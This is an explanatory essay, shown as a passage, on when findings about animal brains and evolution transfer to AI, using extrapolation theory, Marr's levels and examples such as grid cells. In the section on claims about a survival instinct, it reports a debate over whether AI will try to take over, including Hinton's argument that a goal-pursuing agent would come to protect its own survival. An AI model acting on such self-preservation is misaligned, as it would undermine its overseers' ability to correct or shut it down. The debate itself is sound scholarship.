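# When findings about evolved minds apply to artificial intelligence

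## What is at issue when a biologist passes judgment on AI?

Biology and artificial intelligence (AI) have exchanged ideas since 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the brain cell as a logical switch, which laid the groundwork for artificial neural networks. Biologists now also judge what AI is and what it will become, and they reach different conclusions. In May 2026 the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins suggested that the chatbot Claude may be conscious, according to ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026). William Haseltine argued in *A New Form Of Life* (2026) that AI is alive by any working definition that draws on biology. The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger ruled out sentient machines on present computers in *The Cyborg Myth*, a February 2026 talk. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in Scientific American's *Don’t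 Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI will not try to take over, because it never had to evolve.

All these verdicts use findings about *evolved minds*, the minds of organisms with nervous systems shaped by natural selection, to draw conclusions about *engineered AI*, the systems that people design and train. A finding *transfers* when it holds for both. Some findings may hold for anything that learns, while others may depend on having a metabolism, a childhood or a short life. A biologist who knows a finding thoroughly may still not know which kind it is.

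### How evolution and learning build a brain

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs when some heritable variants reproduce more than others. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) likens it to a very slow learning algorithm in which the number of offspring is the reward and the data are the lives of quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. Each animal's learning during its own lifetime is an inner loop within this outer one.

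Evolution, the outer loop, accounts for much animal behaviour. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. A colt walks within hours of birth. Zador explains such innate abilities by competition. An animal has a few days to a few years to feed, fight, flee and mate, so a species that performs at 98% of its adult level at birth will, other things being equal, displace one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. Learning is useful where the world changes faster than genes can. A fruit-eater can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the groves are.

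The DNA that parents pass on holds far too little information to list every connection in a human brain. The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides, which at two bits each makes 6 × 10⁹ bits, less than a gigabyte. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Specifying the target of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so a complete wiring list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador calls this mismatch the *genomic bottleneck*. It does not arise in a small enough animal. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, calculate that a full table of their connections needs at most about 90,000 bits, compared with some 200 million bits of DNA.

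A mammal's genome therefore carries rules for wiring the brain as the animal grows. These rules are like "connect to your four nearest neighbours", but far richer. The review *So Fragile, So Human* traces the process from a single fertilised egg, through an ordered programme of gene activity in the embryo, to a brain of about 86 billion neurons. Experience then strengthens some connections and weakens others. Inheritance and learning work closely together. Rat pups form place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular spot, the first time they explore outside the nest, so the capacity for a mental map is innate. The maps themselves are learned, and new ones form in every new environment. Each of a rat's young inherits half its genome but not its maps, which are lost when the rat dies.

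### How developers build a large language model

A *large language model* is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to act as an assistant or agent. The network consists of layers of simple units, with a number called a weight on each connection between them. Most leading models use an architecture called the transformer, in which an "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most. Engineers choose this layout, and training adjusts the weights from typically random starting values to useful ones.

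During training the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which may be a fragment of a word). The error is L = −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A confident correct guess costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. A procedure called backpropagation works out how L would change if each weight w changed slightly, and every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

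w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

This method is called *gradient descent*, and η sets the size of the step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, states that developers run such training on billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

The result is a base model, with broad knowledge and no particular job. In post-training, developers show it examples of the behaviour they want and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as working code. Frontier developers now add another stage before post-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at NVIDIA, which trains the model on hundreds of billions of tokens of software-engineering material, mixed with a small share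 of records of AI agents at work. After post-training, developers connect the model to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps as an agent, and they run as many copies as customers will pay for.

Zador argues that this training corresponds to both evolution and learning in animals, rather than to learning alone, because an animal starts with a brain that evolution has already structured. He suggests, half seriously, that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name as "supervised learning" for training on labelled examples. Someone who likens training to a childhood will apply different findings to AI than someone who likens it to the history of a species.

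### Where the two differ

| | Organism | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Energy supply | Food that the animal must obtain; a human brain runs on about 20 watts | Electricity that people provide |
| Growth | Develops from one cell, following rules in a genome | Engineers fix the layout; training sets each weight directly |
| Lifespan | Days to decades | No natural term; stored weights do not age |
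| Reproduction | Offspring inherit DNA, with variation | Developers start copies and build successors |
| Learned parameters | Lost at death, except for what others learn by watching or being taught | Anyone who holds the file can copy them exactly |
| Selection | Differences in reproduction, with nobody choosing | Training objectives, human raters, developers' tests, customers |

The energy figures alone don't settle how brains compare with AI. A brain runs on twenty watts, but Leo Kozachkov, a neuroscientist interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), pointed out that his field has not settled what to compare that figure with. If hundreds of millions of years of evolution count as the brain's training, the total energy used is much higher.

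Copying may be the most fundamental difference in the table. A developer adapting an existing model to a new task can start with all its weights, whereas an animal starts with only what its genome can encode. A model can also acquire abilities through distillation, a process resembling schooling in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have transferred considerable ability this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

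Gradient descent alters a single network step by step, without the population, births and deaths that natural selection requires. Selection among variants does occur when raters prefer one answer to another or a company decides which of its models to release, but people set the standard for those choices.

### Three claims in one verdict

Zador and LeCun argue that AI will lack a survival instinct because it did not evolve. Their argument contains three claims.

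1. A biological finding: organisms have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured those that had one.
2. A *bridge premise*: natural selection played no part in making AI, and nothing else in its making does the same work.
3. A claim about AI systems: they will not strive to survive.

A bridge premise usually asserts that the cause of a biological finding is also present in the AI system in question. A verdict that AI will lack some trait requires both that the cause is absent and that nothing else would produce the same behaviour. If selection produces the survival instinct in animals and machines have undergone no selection, machines might still come to protect themselves for another reason. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argues in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that an agent that can set itself subgoals will realise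 it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. He can accept all of the biology and still dispute that selection is the only route to the behaviour.

Each claim calls for different expertise. Evolutionary biologists, neuroscientists and students of animal behaviour can best judge the finding. Those who build and test AI systems can best judge the claim about those systems, which an experiment can refute whatever the theory behind it. The bridge premise requires both kinds of knowledge, because it depends on exactly what causes the trait in animals and what happens in training. LeCun co-wrote the 2019 article, so both kinds were available. Yet he and his co-author rested their case on neuroscience, writing that "to a neuroscientist" the fear of a takeover is "puzzling". A biologist who goes beyond the field's evidence in such a verdict (philosophers call this *epistemic trespassing*)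 does so after stating the biological finding, and readers who know the finding is sound can easily miss the overreach.

### Two ways to go wrong

Some writers treat every feature of brains as a law of intelligence, and so assume that the bridge premise always holds. Zador came close to this in *A critique of pure learning*. He argued that people want an intelligent machine to do the particular set of things that humans can do, and that "only a machine structured similarly to a brain" could do them. He had evidence that networks and children learn differently. One network of the time had trained on more than 10 million labelled questions and answers, and a child would have to ask a question every second for a good part of a year to get as many. But he also wrote that networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning, and that merely scaling them up did not look like the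 way to match even a mouse. His claim about language and reasoning no longer holds. By 2025 models were scoring at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, using transformers, whose design owes little to the wiring of the cortex. A defender could reply that a transformer is still a neural network, and so is somewhat like a brain. That may be right, but the defender would then have to specify which similarities matter, because the phrase "structured similarly" doesn't identify them.

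Zador adds that an aeroplane is fast but cannot dive into the water to catch a fish. That is true, but it does not show that a machine would need feathers to catch fish.

It is also a mistake to dismiss biology because machines are made differently. People who do so often point out that planes fly without flapping their wings, but birds and planes both stay up by moving air over a wing, and the same physics applies to both. AI has also borrowed successfully from biology. Networks that recognise objects in images detect edges, then shapes, then whole objects, a scheme taken from what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the visual cortex of cats. A biological idea can be useful to AI even if it is wrong about biology. The historian of science Matthew Cobb calls McCulloch and Pitts's account of the neuron "complete rubbish", but the networks that descend from it work.

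Zador put out two publications within weeks of each other in 2019. In August he judged what a machine would be able to do by its likeness to the brain, and in September he judged what it would want by its unlikeness to evolved creatures. These views are consistent, since abilities and motives may well have different causes. But they rest on separate bridge premises, and evidence for one premise does not support the other.

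### Do brains compute?

Deciding whether a brain is a computer would settle all the bridge premises together. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a chief technology officer at Google, believes that it is. In a talk covered in Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial*, he said the premise of computational neuroscience is not that brains are like computers "but that they are computers". He does not mean that they resemble laptops. His *Is Life a Form of Computation?* describes biological computing as noisy, decentralised and massively parallel, with some 300 quintillion ribosomes (the cell's protein factories) at work in one body. His case rests on a classic result of computer science, that any general-purpose computer can emulate any other, though perhaps extremely slowly. His example is a self-reproducing machine that the mathematician John von Neumann designed on paper as a pattern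 on a grid. An ordinary computer ran it in 1994, and the pattern needed 63 billion time steps to copy itself.

Jaeger holds that living beings, brains included, are "not even like computers at all", because their functions arise differently. A factory builds a computer, programmers supply its rules, and the software cannot remake the hardware it runs on. A cell has no such division. Enzymes assemble protein chains, the chains fold into working proteins only in the right chemical surroundings, and proteins in the cell's membrane maintain those surroundings. Each process depends on the others, and nothing from outside directs them. Jaeger infers that nobody can list in advance everything a cell might do, so no program can capture it all. By this standard, von Neumann's machine is not self-made, because people supplied both its rules and the computer it runs on. Jaeger bases the inference on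 the work of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, but he describes that work inconsistently, writing first that Rosen proved the point mathematically and then calling it Rosen's conjecture. *Brains beyond computers* (Brette, 2026) argues against the machine view on different grounds, that a machine is an artefact someone made for a purpose and nobody made the brain.

Neither position settles a particular case. If Agüera y Arcas is right, a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does, but that doesn't tell us whether a given language model fears being switched off. If Jaeger is right that cells make themselves and computers do not, his conclusion that talk of machines with general intelligence is "moot speculation" still depends on a further premise, that thinking requires self-manufacture. The liver manufactures itself as thoroughly as the brain does and does not think, so self-manufacture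 is not enough for thought, though it could still be necessary. Programs that win mathematical Olympiad medals without any metabolism are strong evidence that it is not necessary for mathematical reasoning, but they are not evidence about whether it is necessary for sentience.

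## Under what conditions does a finding about organisms hold for machines?

Toxicologists who want to know whether a substance causes cancer in people cannot ethically give it to people, so they give it to rats and must then decide whether the result holds for humans. Philosophers call this step *extrapolation* from a source (the rat) to a target (the human). *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) rates the account of extrapolation in Daniel Steel's *Across the Boundaries* (2008) as the best so far. When a biologist uses a finding about organisms to judge AI, the organism is the source, the AI system is the target, and the bridge premise has to justify the step between them.

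### From rats to people

The least demanding method, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a finding carries over unless someone knows a reason why it should not. Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that the less anyone knows about the source and the target, the fewer differences they can name, and the safer the extrapolation looks. Scientists who rely on the method usually limit it to related species, since a mechanism that two species inherited from a common ancestor may well work alike in both. This reasoning does not apply to a rat and a language model, because they have no common ancestor.

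Before applying a finding from one system to another, researchers have to check that the two are alike in the respects that matter. Suppose X causes Y in rats through an intermediate step Z. To be sure that the same happens in people, researchers would check that X leads to Z in people and that Z leads to Y. But if they established both, they would already know that X causes Y in people, without relying on the rat study. This problem is called the *extrapolator's circle*, and critics of animal experiments use it to argue that such experiments are either unjustified or unnecessary.

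Steel replies that partial knowledge of the target can be enough. In the method he calls comparative process tracing, researchers first work out the whole mechanism in the source. They then compare source and target only at the stages where they are most likely to differ, preferably at a late stage that every effect has to pass through. If a change in the cause shows up at that late stage in the target, earlier differences did not block it.

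His main example is aflatoxins, a family of poisons produced by mould. They cause liver cancer in rats, but experimenters did not find the effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins had more liver cancer than others, but many of those exposed also carried hepatitis B, a leading cause of the disease. So researchers compared how the three species break the poison down. The first phase is similar in all three, though fastest in mice. In the second phase, mice detoxify the product very effectively, while rats and humans do not. The remaining poison binds to DNA and produces a characteristic mutation, which researchers found both in living rats and in human cells in a dish. They could therefore conclude that the rat was the better guide to humans without giving people the poison or tracing the entire process in a person.

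According to Russo (2009) in *Comparative process tracing*, Steel's result holds only if no branch of the mechanism in the source works against the others and at least some members of the target population have the mechanism intact. Under those conditions, the method shows that aflatoxin promotes cancer in humans, but not how strongly. Human cells in a dish formed more of the damaging DNA complexes than the cells of living rats did, which suggests that the effect in humans is at least as large. Trott notes, however, that a fair comparison would also use rat cells in a dish. Russo adds that quite different mechanisms can produce the same statistics. A neural network that makes the same mistakes as people may make them for other reasons, and will then behave differently from people as soon as conditions change.

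Predicting the effects of something that has not happened yet is much harder than finding the cause of a past event. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, observes that in the aflatoxin case both the exposure and the cancers had already occurred in humans, so researchers only had to decide whether one had caused the other. Free bed nets may have cut malaria in one region, but where nobody has ever owned one, no survey data can show whether people will hang the nets over their beds or fish with them. Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the mechanism separately, for instance by trying the insecticide on local mosquitoes, and asking residents what they would do with a net.

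Some claims about AI concern present-day systems, and others concern systems that nobody has built. Researchers can experiment on a present-day system directly and retrain it with one ingredient removed, which they can't do with a human community. They can therefore use the animal finding as a source of hypotheses and test those hypotheses by experiment. For a system that nobody has built, they have to reason from the parts of the mechanism that it will probably share with present systems, and their conclusion can be no more certain than their guess that it will share them.

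### The fact behind an analogy

Steel has conceded that comparative process tracing is a form of reasoning by analogy, and philosophers have tried for centuries to find a formula that separates good analogies from bad ones. In the simplest formula, if two things are alike in one respect and the first has some further property, then the second has it too. John Norton shows in *The Material Theory of Induction* that this permits bad inferences as well as good ones. It supports Galileo's inference from shadows to mountains on the Moon, but also the mistaken inference from dark depressions to lunar seas. Nineteenth-century physicists made a similar mistake when they reasoned that light, being a wave like sound, must travel through a medium. Later philosophers proposed elaborate ways to weigh similarities against differences, but these still rely on somebody's judgement at the crucial step.

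Norton concludes that there is no general formula for deciding when an analogy holds. An analogy is only as good as the particular fact that warrants it, and scientists have to establish that fact as they would any other. Galileo saw bright points appear ahead of the advancing edge of daylight on the Moon, then grow and merge with it, as sunlit peaks do on Earth at dawn. The warranting fact was that the dark patches are shadows cast by straight rays of light. Once he accepted that, he could use geometry to infer that the Moon has mountains and to calculate their height, up to four miles. The Earth was only a convenient illustration, and he could just as well have described a head turning towards a lantern, where the tip of the nose lights up first.

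Engineers treat the *Reynolds analogy* the same way. Hot gas flowing through a tube loses both momentum and heat to the walls. According to the analogy, the same process causes both losses, so f/8 = St, where f measures friction and St measures the rate of heat transfer. The equation is useful because friction is easier to measure than heat transfer. Engineers found by measurement that it holds roughly for gases in turbulent flow, but not for liquids in turbulent flow or for any fluid in smooth flow.

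By this standard, "a neural network is like a brain" does not justify any conclusion by itself. A usable premise would be a fact about the network itself, for example that each added connection uses up a limited resource. Given such a fact, we could draw the conclusion without referring to the brain, just as Galileo could draw his without referring to the Earth. Norton's approach helps least when nobody can yet examine the target, so the difficulty about future AI remains.

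### Marr's levels of analysis

The vision scientist David Marr described information-processing systems at three levels, and separating these levels helps to find the relevant fact (*Vision*, 1982). The computational level is what a system computes and why. The next level down is the representations it uses and the algorithm, the steps by which it gets from input to output. The lowest level is the physical implementation, in cells or transistors. Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying flight through feathers alone, since only aerodynamics explains why feathers have the form they do.

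According to David Marr, part of the retina's work is to compute ∇²G * I, where I is the image, G is a bell-shaped filter that blurs it slightly, and ∇² is an operation that responds where brightness changes abruptly. Graham Nudd of the Hughes Research Laboratories built a silicon chip that performs the same computation at the speed of television. The chip and the retina have almost nothing physical in common, yet the same formula describes this computation in both.

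Two systems can compute the same thing with different algorithms if their hardware differs. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, illustrates this with the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. With a fast digital memory, one would compute it step by step using the fast Fourier transform algorithm, but with a laser and photographic plates, one would use an optical method that handles the whole signal at once. A finding about what a system must compute can therefore hold for any system with the same problem to solve, but a finding about the algorithm will hold only if the hardware is similar too. Findings about the implementation, such as which chemical carries a signal between two cells, will seldom transfer.

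Marr admitted that the levels are not completely independent. In simple cases, a computer can solve the equations that recover an object's shape from its shading, but he suspected that this would be unreasonably difficult for networks of neurons. People judge shape from shading rather badly, and he thought they might use a "poor man's version" of the theory. A psychologist who inferred what the task requires from human performance would mistake a limit of the hardware for a feature of the problem.

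It can also be unclear what problem a system is solving. Marr pointed out that a frog's apparent fly detector responds to small, moving, black spots of about the right size, which is usually good enough in a pond. Language models train on predicting the next token, a problem no animal ever had to solve, so even a finding at Marr's top level does not automatically apply to them. Methods of investigation apply more easily. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the techniques of cognitive science to study language models at each of Marr's levels, which does not require the models to work as people do.

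### Three reasons why an organism has a trait

One organ can combine traits with different causes. To form an image, an eye must send light from different directions to different places. This is a requirement of optics, so it applies to cameras too. The human eye sees sharply only at the centre of gaze, because sharp vision everywhere would require a far thicker optic nerve and far more brain tissue. That constraint is biological, and a camera with a fast cable does not need this arrangement. The human eye also has a blind spot, because in vertebrates the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it. The octopus has a similar eye but no blind spot, because its fibres run behind the retina. This difference comes from how the two kinds of eye first evolved, not from optics or the needs of living tissue.

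A trait that evolved because it solves a problem should turn up in any system that has to solve the same problem, and a trait that evolved because of some limit should turn up wherever a similar limit applies. We have no reason to expect a machine to share a trait that arose by historical accident, unless its designers copy it.

Biologists have often been slow to consider history. In *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm*, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin (1979) accused their colleagues of splitting the organism into separate traits and inventing an adaptive purpose for each. The spandrels in the basilica of San Marco in Venice are the curved triangular spaces between the arches that support a dome. They are a by-product of putting a dome on arches, though mosaics fill them so well that the building might seem to have been planned around them. Gould and Lewontin held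 that many traits arise in a similar way. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia notes that they gave a central role to limits on how organisms develop and on how one species can evolve from another.

Every dome set on arches has spandrels, the spaces left between the arches, as a by-product of its structure. A by-product of the way brains are organised could likewise appear in a network organised in the same way, even though it is useless in both. Extrapolating it to a machine requires knowing which feature of the brain's organisation produces it.

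### The binding-constraint test

Constrained optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best option within given limits, turns this sorting into a test. Let x be a design, f(x) its performance at the task, and gᵢ(x) the amount of some resource i that it uses, such as energy or space, of which bᵢ is available. The best design x* solves

maximise f(x), subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ bᵢ for every i.

We can test whether a limit influenced the optimal design, x*, by removing that limit and solving the problem again. If x* stays the same, the limit had no influence, and a finding about the design can transfer to a machine that lacks the limit. If x* changes, the limit is *binding*, and the finding transfers only to systems with a similar limit.

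In an invented example, performance on a task is f(n) = n − n²/200, where n is the number of connections an animal devotes to it. Extra connections help up to n = 100 and do harm beyond that. An animal with enough energy for 150 connections will do best with 100, and so will a machine with unlimited power. An animal with energy for only 60 will do best with 60, but a machine with cheap electricity should use more, because at 60 one more connection would still add about 0.4 to performance (the slope, 1 − n/100). Economists call this gain the shadow price of the constraint, and it is zero when the limit has no effect.

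A biologist who counts 60 connections cannot tell from the count alone which case it is. Deciding requires evidence about the constraint, such as a comparison of animals with different energy budgets. Limited energy and the genomic bottleneck are obvious candidates for binding constraints on brains. Other features, such as the critical periods of childhood when experience has lasting effects, are harder to classify.

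A shadow price of zero does not fully settle the matter, because it describes only the effect of relaxing a limit slightly. Slightly lighter engines did not help steamships fly, but much lighter ones made aircraft possible. The test therefore requires imagining the limit gone, which is harder than measuring the effect of a small change.

A finding can pass the test and still not hold for a machine. The machine must also face the same problem, so that f is the same function, and it may have binding constraints that animals lack. Computer chips, for instance, multiply large tables of numbers very fast but are slow to fetch data from memory, which favours some designs over others.

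The test's most serious weakness is that it compares best solutions, which evolution does not reliably find. Natural selection can only act on variants that arise, and each intermediate step has to leave its bearers able to compete. Chance also removes good variants, especially in small populations. The blind spot in the vertebrate eye has persisted in this way for hundreds of millions of years, although an eye can work without one, as the octopus's does. An observed trait may therefore differ from x*, in which case calculating how x* would change explains little about why the animal has the trait.

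One can rescue the test by counting history as another constraint, so that the design must be reachable from a given ancestor by small, viable steps. The test then correctly attributes the blind spot to a constraint that machines do not share. But this makes the method dangerously flexible, because someone with enough imagination can find constraints under which any trait is optimal. Gould and Lewontin objected to this habit in their opponents, who allowed that competing demands could keep a trait from perfection and then counted the imperfect result as another adaptation. A constraint should count only if there is evidence for it apart from the trait it is meant to explain.

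Like evolution, gradient descent improves a system in small steps from wherever it starts. Training may therefore fail to reach the best design, even when that design is the same for a brain and a machine.

### Why no bird weighs as much as an aeroplane

Flight shows the test at work on a case whose outcome everybody knows. The lift on a wing is

lift = ½ρV²SC,

where ρ is the density of the air, V the speed, S the area of the wing, and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. In level flight the lift equals the weight W, so V² = 2W/(ρSC).

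Among birds of the same shape but different sizes, weight W grows with the cube of length and wing area S with the square, so S grows as W^(2/3). Substituting this into the formula shows that V² grows as W/W^(2/3) = W^(1/3), so speed V grows as **W^(1/6)**. For a given shape and angle, drag is a fixed fraction of lift, so the thrust a bird needs grows in proportion to W. Power is thrust times speed, so the power needed grows as W × W^(1/6) = **W^(7/6)**.

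As birds get heavier, the power their muscles can supply grows more slowly than the power they need to fly. The force of a muscle depends on its cross-section and the distance it shortens depends on its length, so the work it does in one stroke is proportional to its volume, and hence to the bird's weight. Larger birds also beat their wings less often, so muscle power grows at most in proportion to weight. A bird 64 times as heavy as another of the same shape has to fly twice as fast and needs 128 times the power, but its muscles supply at most 64 times as much. Above some weight, a bird's muscles can't supply enough power for flight.

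In an 1888 article in *Popular Science Monthly*, Joseph LeConte, a geologist at the University of California who also wrote on physiology and evolution, considered it proved that a flying machine carrying its fuel and an engineer was physically impossible. He argued that no animal much above fifty pounds can fly, and that this was the most nature could achieve. Because he thought the animal body was far more effective than any machine people could hope to build, he concluded that a flying machine would also have to stay under fifty pounds. With its fuel and engineer, it would weigh at least three or four hundred.

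The Wright brothers had already flown when The Popular Science Monthly printed a survey of aeronautics by the engineer Octave Chanute (1904). Their machine of 17 December 1903 weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot. The same lift equation applies to it and to birds, and the relation between weight and speed holds roughly from fruit flies to airliners. The value for muscle power did not carry over. In Khosrowi's terms, birds and aircraft share the structure of the mechanism and differ in one of its parameters. Muscle's power per pound limits large birds, so a weight limit derived from it applies only to machines whose engines produce as little power per pound as muscle does.

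LeConte's conclusion was very sensitive to p, the power available per pound. A flier of a given shape can stay up if pW is at least kW^(7/6), where W is its weight and k is a constant for that shape, so its weight limit is (p/k)⁶. To raise that limit from fifty pounds to four hundred, an engine needs only 8^(1/6) ≈ 1.4 times as much power per pound as muscle. LeConte's proof of impossibility therefore assumed that no engineer would ever build such an engine.

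The Wrights also changed the shape, giving their machine about 510 square feet of wing. Each square foot therefore carried less weight than on a condor, which reduced the speed and power required. The fifty-pound limit was wrong for animals too, because LeConte had assumed that no animal heavier than the largest living fliers could fly. Palaeontologists have since found pterosaurs, extinct flying reptiles, that they estimate weighed 200 kilograms or more.

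In 1853, a contributor to Scientific American had proposed a better procedure, which was to calculate the ratio of a flying ship's power to its weight before building it. The writer complained that nobody had determined this ratio for birds, and held that a machine with a lower ratio than theirs must fail. That rule was too strict, since larger wings can make up for a weaker engine. But the procedure measured the machine itself, and following it would have exposed the weak premise in the argument LeConte made 35 years later.

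## Which features of brains have reappeared in artificial networks?

Brains and artificial networks may share features because they face the same problems, as birds and aeroplanes do. Researchers can look for these features directly because they can read every weight in a trained network and record the activity of every unit. If a feature of the brain appears in a network, which has no metabolism, childhood or ancestors, then the feature doesn't require any of them.

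Whether a brain feature found in an artificial network is a natural result of learning depends on how it got there. It *emerged* if training produced it without anyone specifying it. If engineers copied it from an animal, its presence shows only that the copy works. Researchers can also select a feature by trying different set-ups until a network resembles the brain, then reporting that network. In that case, the resemblance may reflect what they already knew about brains.

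### Edge filters

Many cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to an edge or bar in one small part of the visual field, at one angle and of roughly one width. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether such cells follow from two general aims: to preserve the information in an image, and to describe it with few active units at a time. Their program treats a patch of an image, I, as a weighted sum of patterns φᵢ:

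I(x,y) ≈ Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x,y)

The same patterns serve for every patch, and only the weights aᵢ differ. Gradient descent adjusts the patterns to reduce the cost

E = Σₓ,ᵧ [I(x,y) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x,y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ).

The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the patch. The second penalises codes that use many patterns, for instance with S(a) = log(1 + a²), and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The program started with 192 random patterns and processed about 400,000 patches, each 16 pixels square, from ten photographs of scenery in the American northwest. The vast majority of the patterns became short edges of various angles and sizes. On average, they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for real cells, and each covered 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency, compared with about 1.5 for real cells.

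These edges came from the structure of the photographs. The same method produced single pixels from artificial images of scattered single pixels, and gratings from images made of gratings. Olshausen and Field wrote that their result "should not come as a surprise", because natural scenes contain short, oriented structures. The result also depends on the method, since principal components analysis, a standard way of summarising data, yields patterns that spread across the whole patch and mostly do not resemble the receptive fields of any known cell.

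But they knew the answer beforehand, and earlier attempts with other methods had failed, so a sceptic could suspect that they had simply found an aim that produced the expected cells. Networks built for another purpose remove most of that suspicion. Engineers train image networks to label photographs, usually without any penalty like S, and edge filters still appear in the early layers, as Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) note in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. In many of these networks, the engineers decided that each early unit would receive input from only a small patch of the image, but the angles of the edge filters came from training.

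Some modellers doubt that the cortex could run the 1996 learning rule, because each connection seems to need information about distant neurons. If they are right, the cortex would use a different algorithm, in Marr's terms, but the explanation from natural images would still hold. More seriously, that explanation doesn't account for everything these cells do, such as responding to movement in one direction, or for the more complex cells at later stages of vision.

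### Reward prediction errors

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning in the early 1980s by drawing on experiments about how animals learn to predict, so it did not emerge in artificial networks on its own. In one experiment, a rat that has learned to expect food after a light learns nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light. The food no longer surprises the rat, which suggests that animals learn from errors in their predictions.

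The algorithm estimates a value V(s) for each situation s, which is the total reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less. It could correct the estimate once all the rewards had arrived, but it would then have to remember everything that led up to them. There is a quicker way. If the estimates are right, V(s) equals, on average, the next reward r plus the value of the next situation s′ multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The algorithm can therefore calculate an error after every step,

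δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

and move V(s) a little in the direction of δ.

Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable moment, juice worth 1 follows, and γ = 1. At first every V is 0, so δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 when the juice arrives. After training, V jumps from 0 to 1 when the light comes on, so δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 at that moment. When the expected juice arrives, δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice does not arrive, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

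*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) described the same sequence in monkeys that learned to touch a lever for juice when a light came on. Midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a signalling chemical, at first fired a burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired at the light instead. When a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped just when the juice was due, more than a second after the light.

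Sutton and Barto had based their model on behaviour, so its match with the activity of single neurons was new evidence that brains use something like δ. The match isn't evidence that networks develop δ without being designed to.

A later refinement was developed in AI and then applied to the brain. AI researchers found that programs often learn much better if they predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. They can do this by running many predictors side by side, each with a different relative weighting of positive and negative errors. If a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10, a predictor that weights both kinds of error equally settles at 5. One that weights positive errors three times as heavily settles at the prediction V where 3(10 − V) = V, which is 7.5, and one with the opposite weighting settles at 2.5. A reward of 6 would then produce a negative error in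 the predictor at 7.5 and positive errors in the other two.

In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) looked for such a spread in mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid at random. If all dopamine neurons compared rewards with the average, they should all switch from reduced to increased firing at about the same amount. But 5 microlitres significantly raised the firing of 13 of 40 neurons and lowered that of 10. In a second task, smells signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reward. Ten of 31 neurons reacted to the 50% smell as if reward were more likely than that, and nine as if it were less likely. Chance alone would produce about three such neurons in total.

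Engineers adopted the refinement because it improved performance, and researchers later found something like it in mice. This is good evidence that it suits any system that learns from uncertain rewards, even though engineers borrowed the basic algorithm from animals. The neuroscience is still unsettled. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports the same pattern in the cortex of primates, but the theory does not explain all the diversity among neurons there. Dopamine signals also differ between regions of the striatum, a major target of dopamine neurons. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* attributes these differences to learned values that decay at different rates, so a single δ for the whole brain is probably too simple.

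### Grid cells

When a rat runs around a room, each grid cell in its entorhinal cortex fires at many places that form a triangular lattice across the floor. The cells belong to groups called modules, and the lattice spacing in one module is about 1.4 times that in the next. Many neuroscientists think these cells help the animal work out its position from its own movements, a skill called path integration.

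Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, trained a network to use its speed and turning rate in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells and of cells that signal head direction. In one layer, 129 of 512 units (25%) developed grid-like patterns. Their spacings clustered around three values, each about 1.5 times the one below. The team retrained the network 100 times, with similar results. An agent using this network then outperformed an expert human at reaching goals in virtual mazes, and took shortcuts as soon as they opened. DeepMind, where most of the team worked, announced that the grid units had "spontaneously emerged", but they did not appear when the team trained the network without regularisation such as dropout, which randomly silenced half the units in that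 layer at every step.

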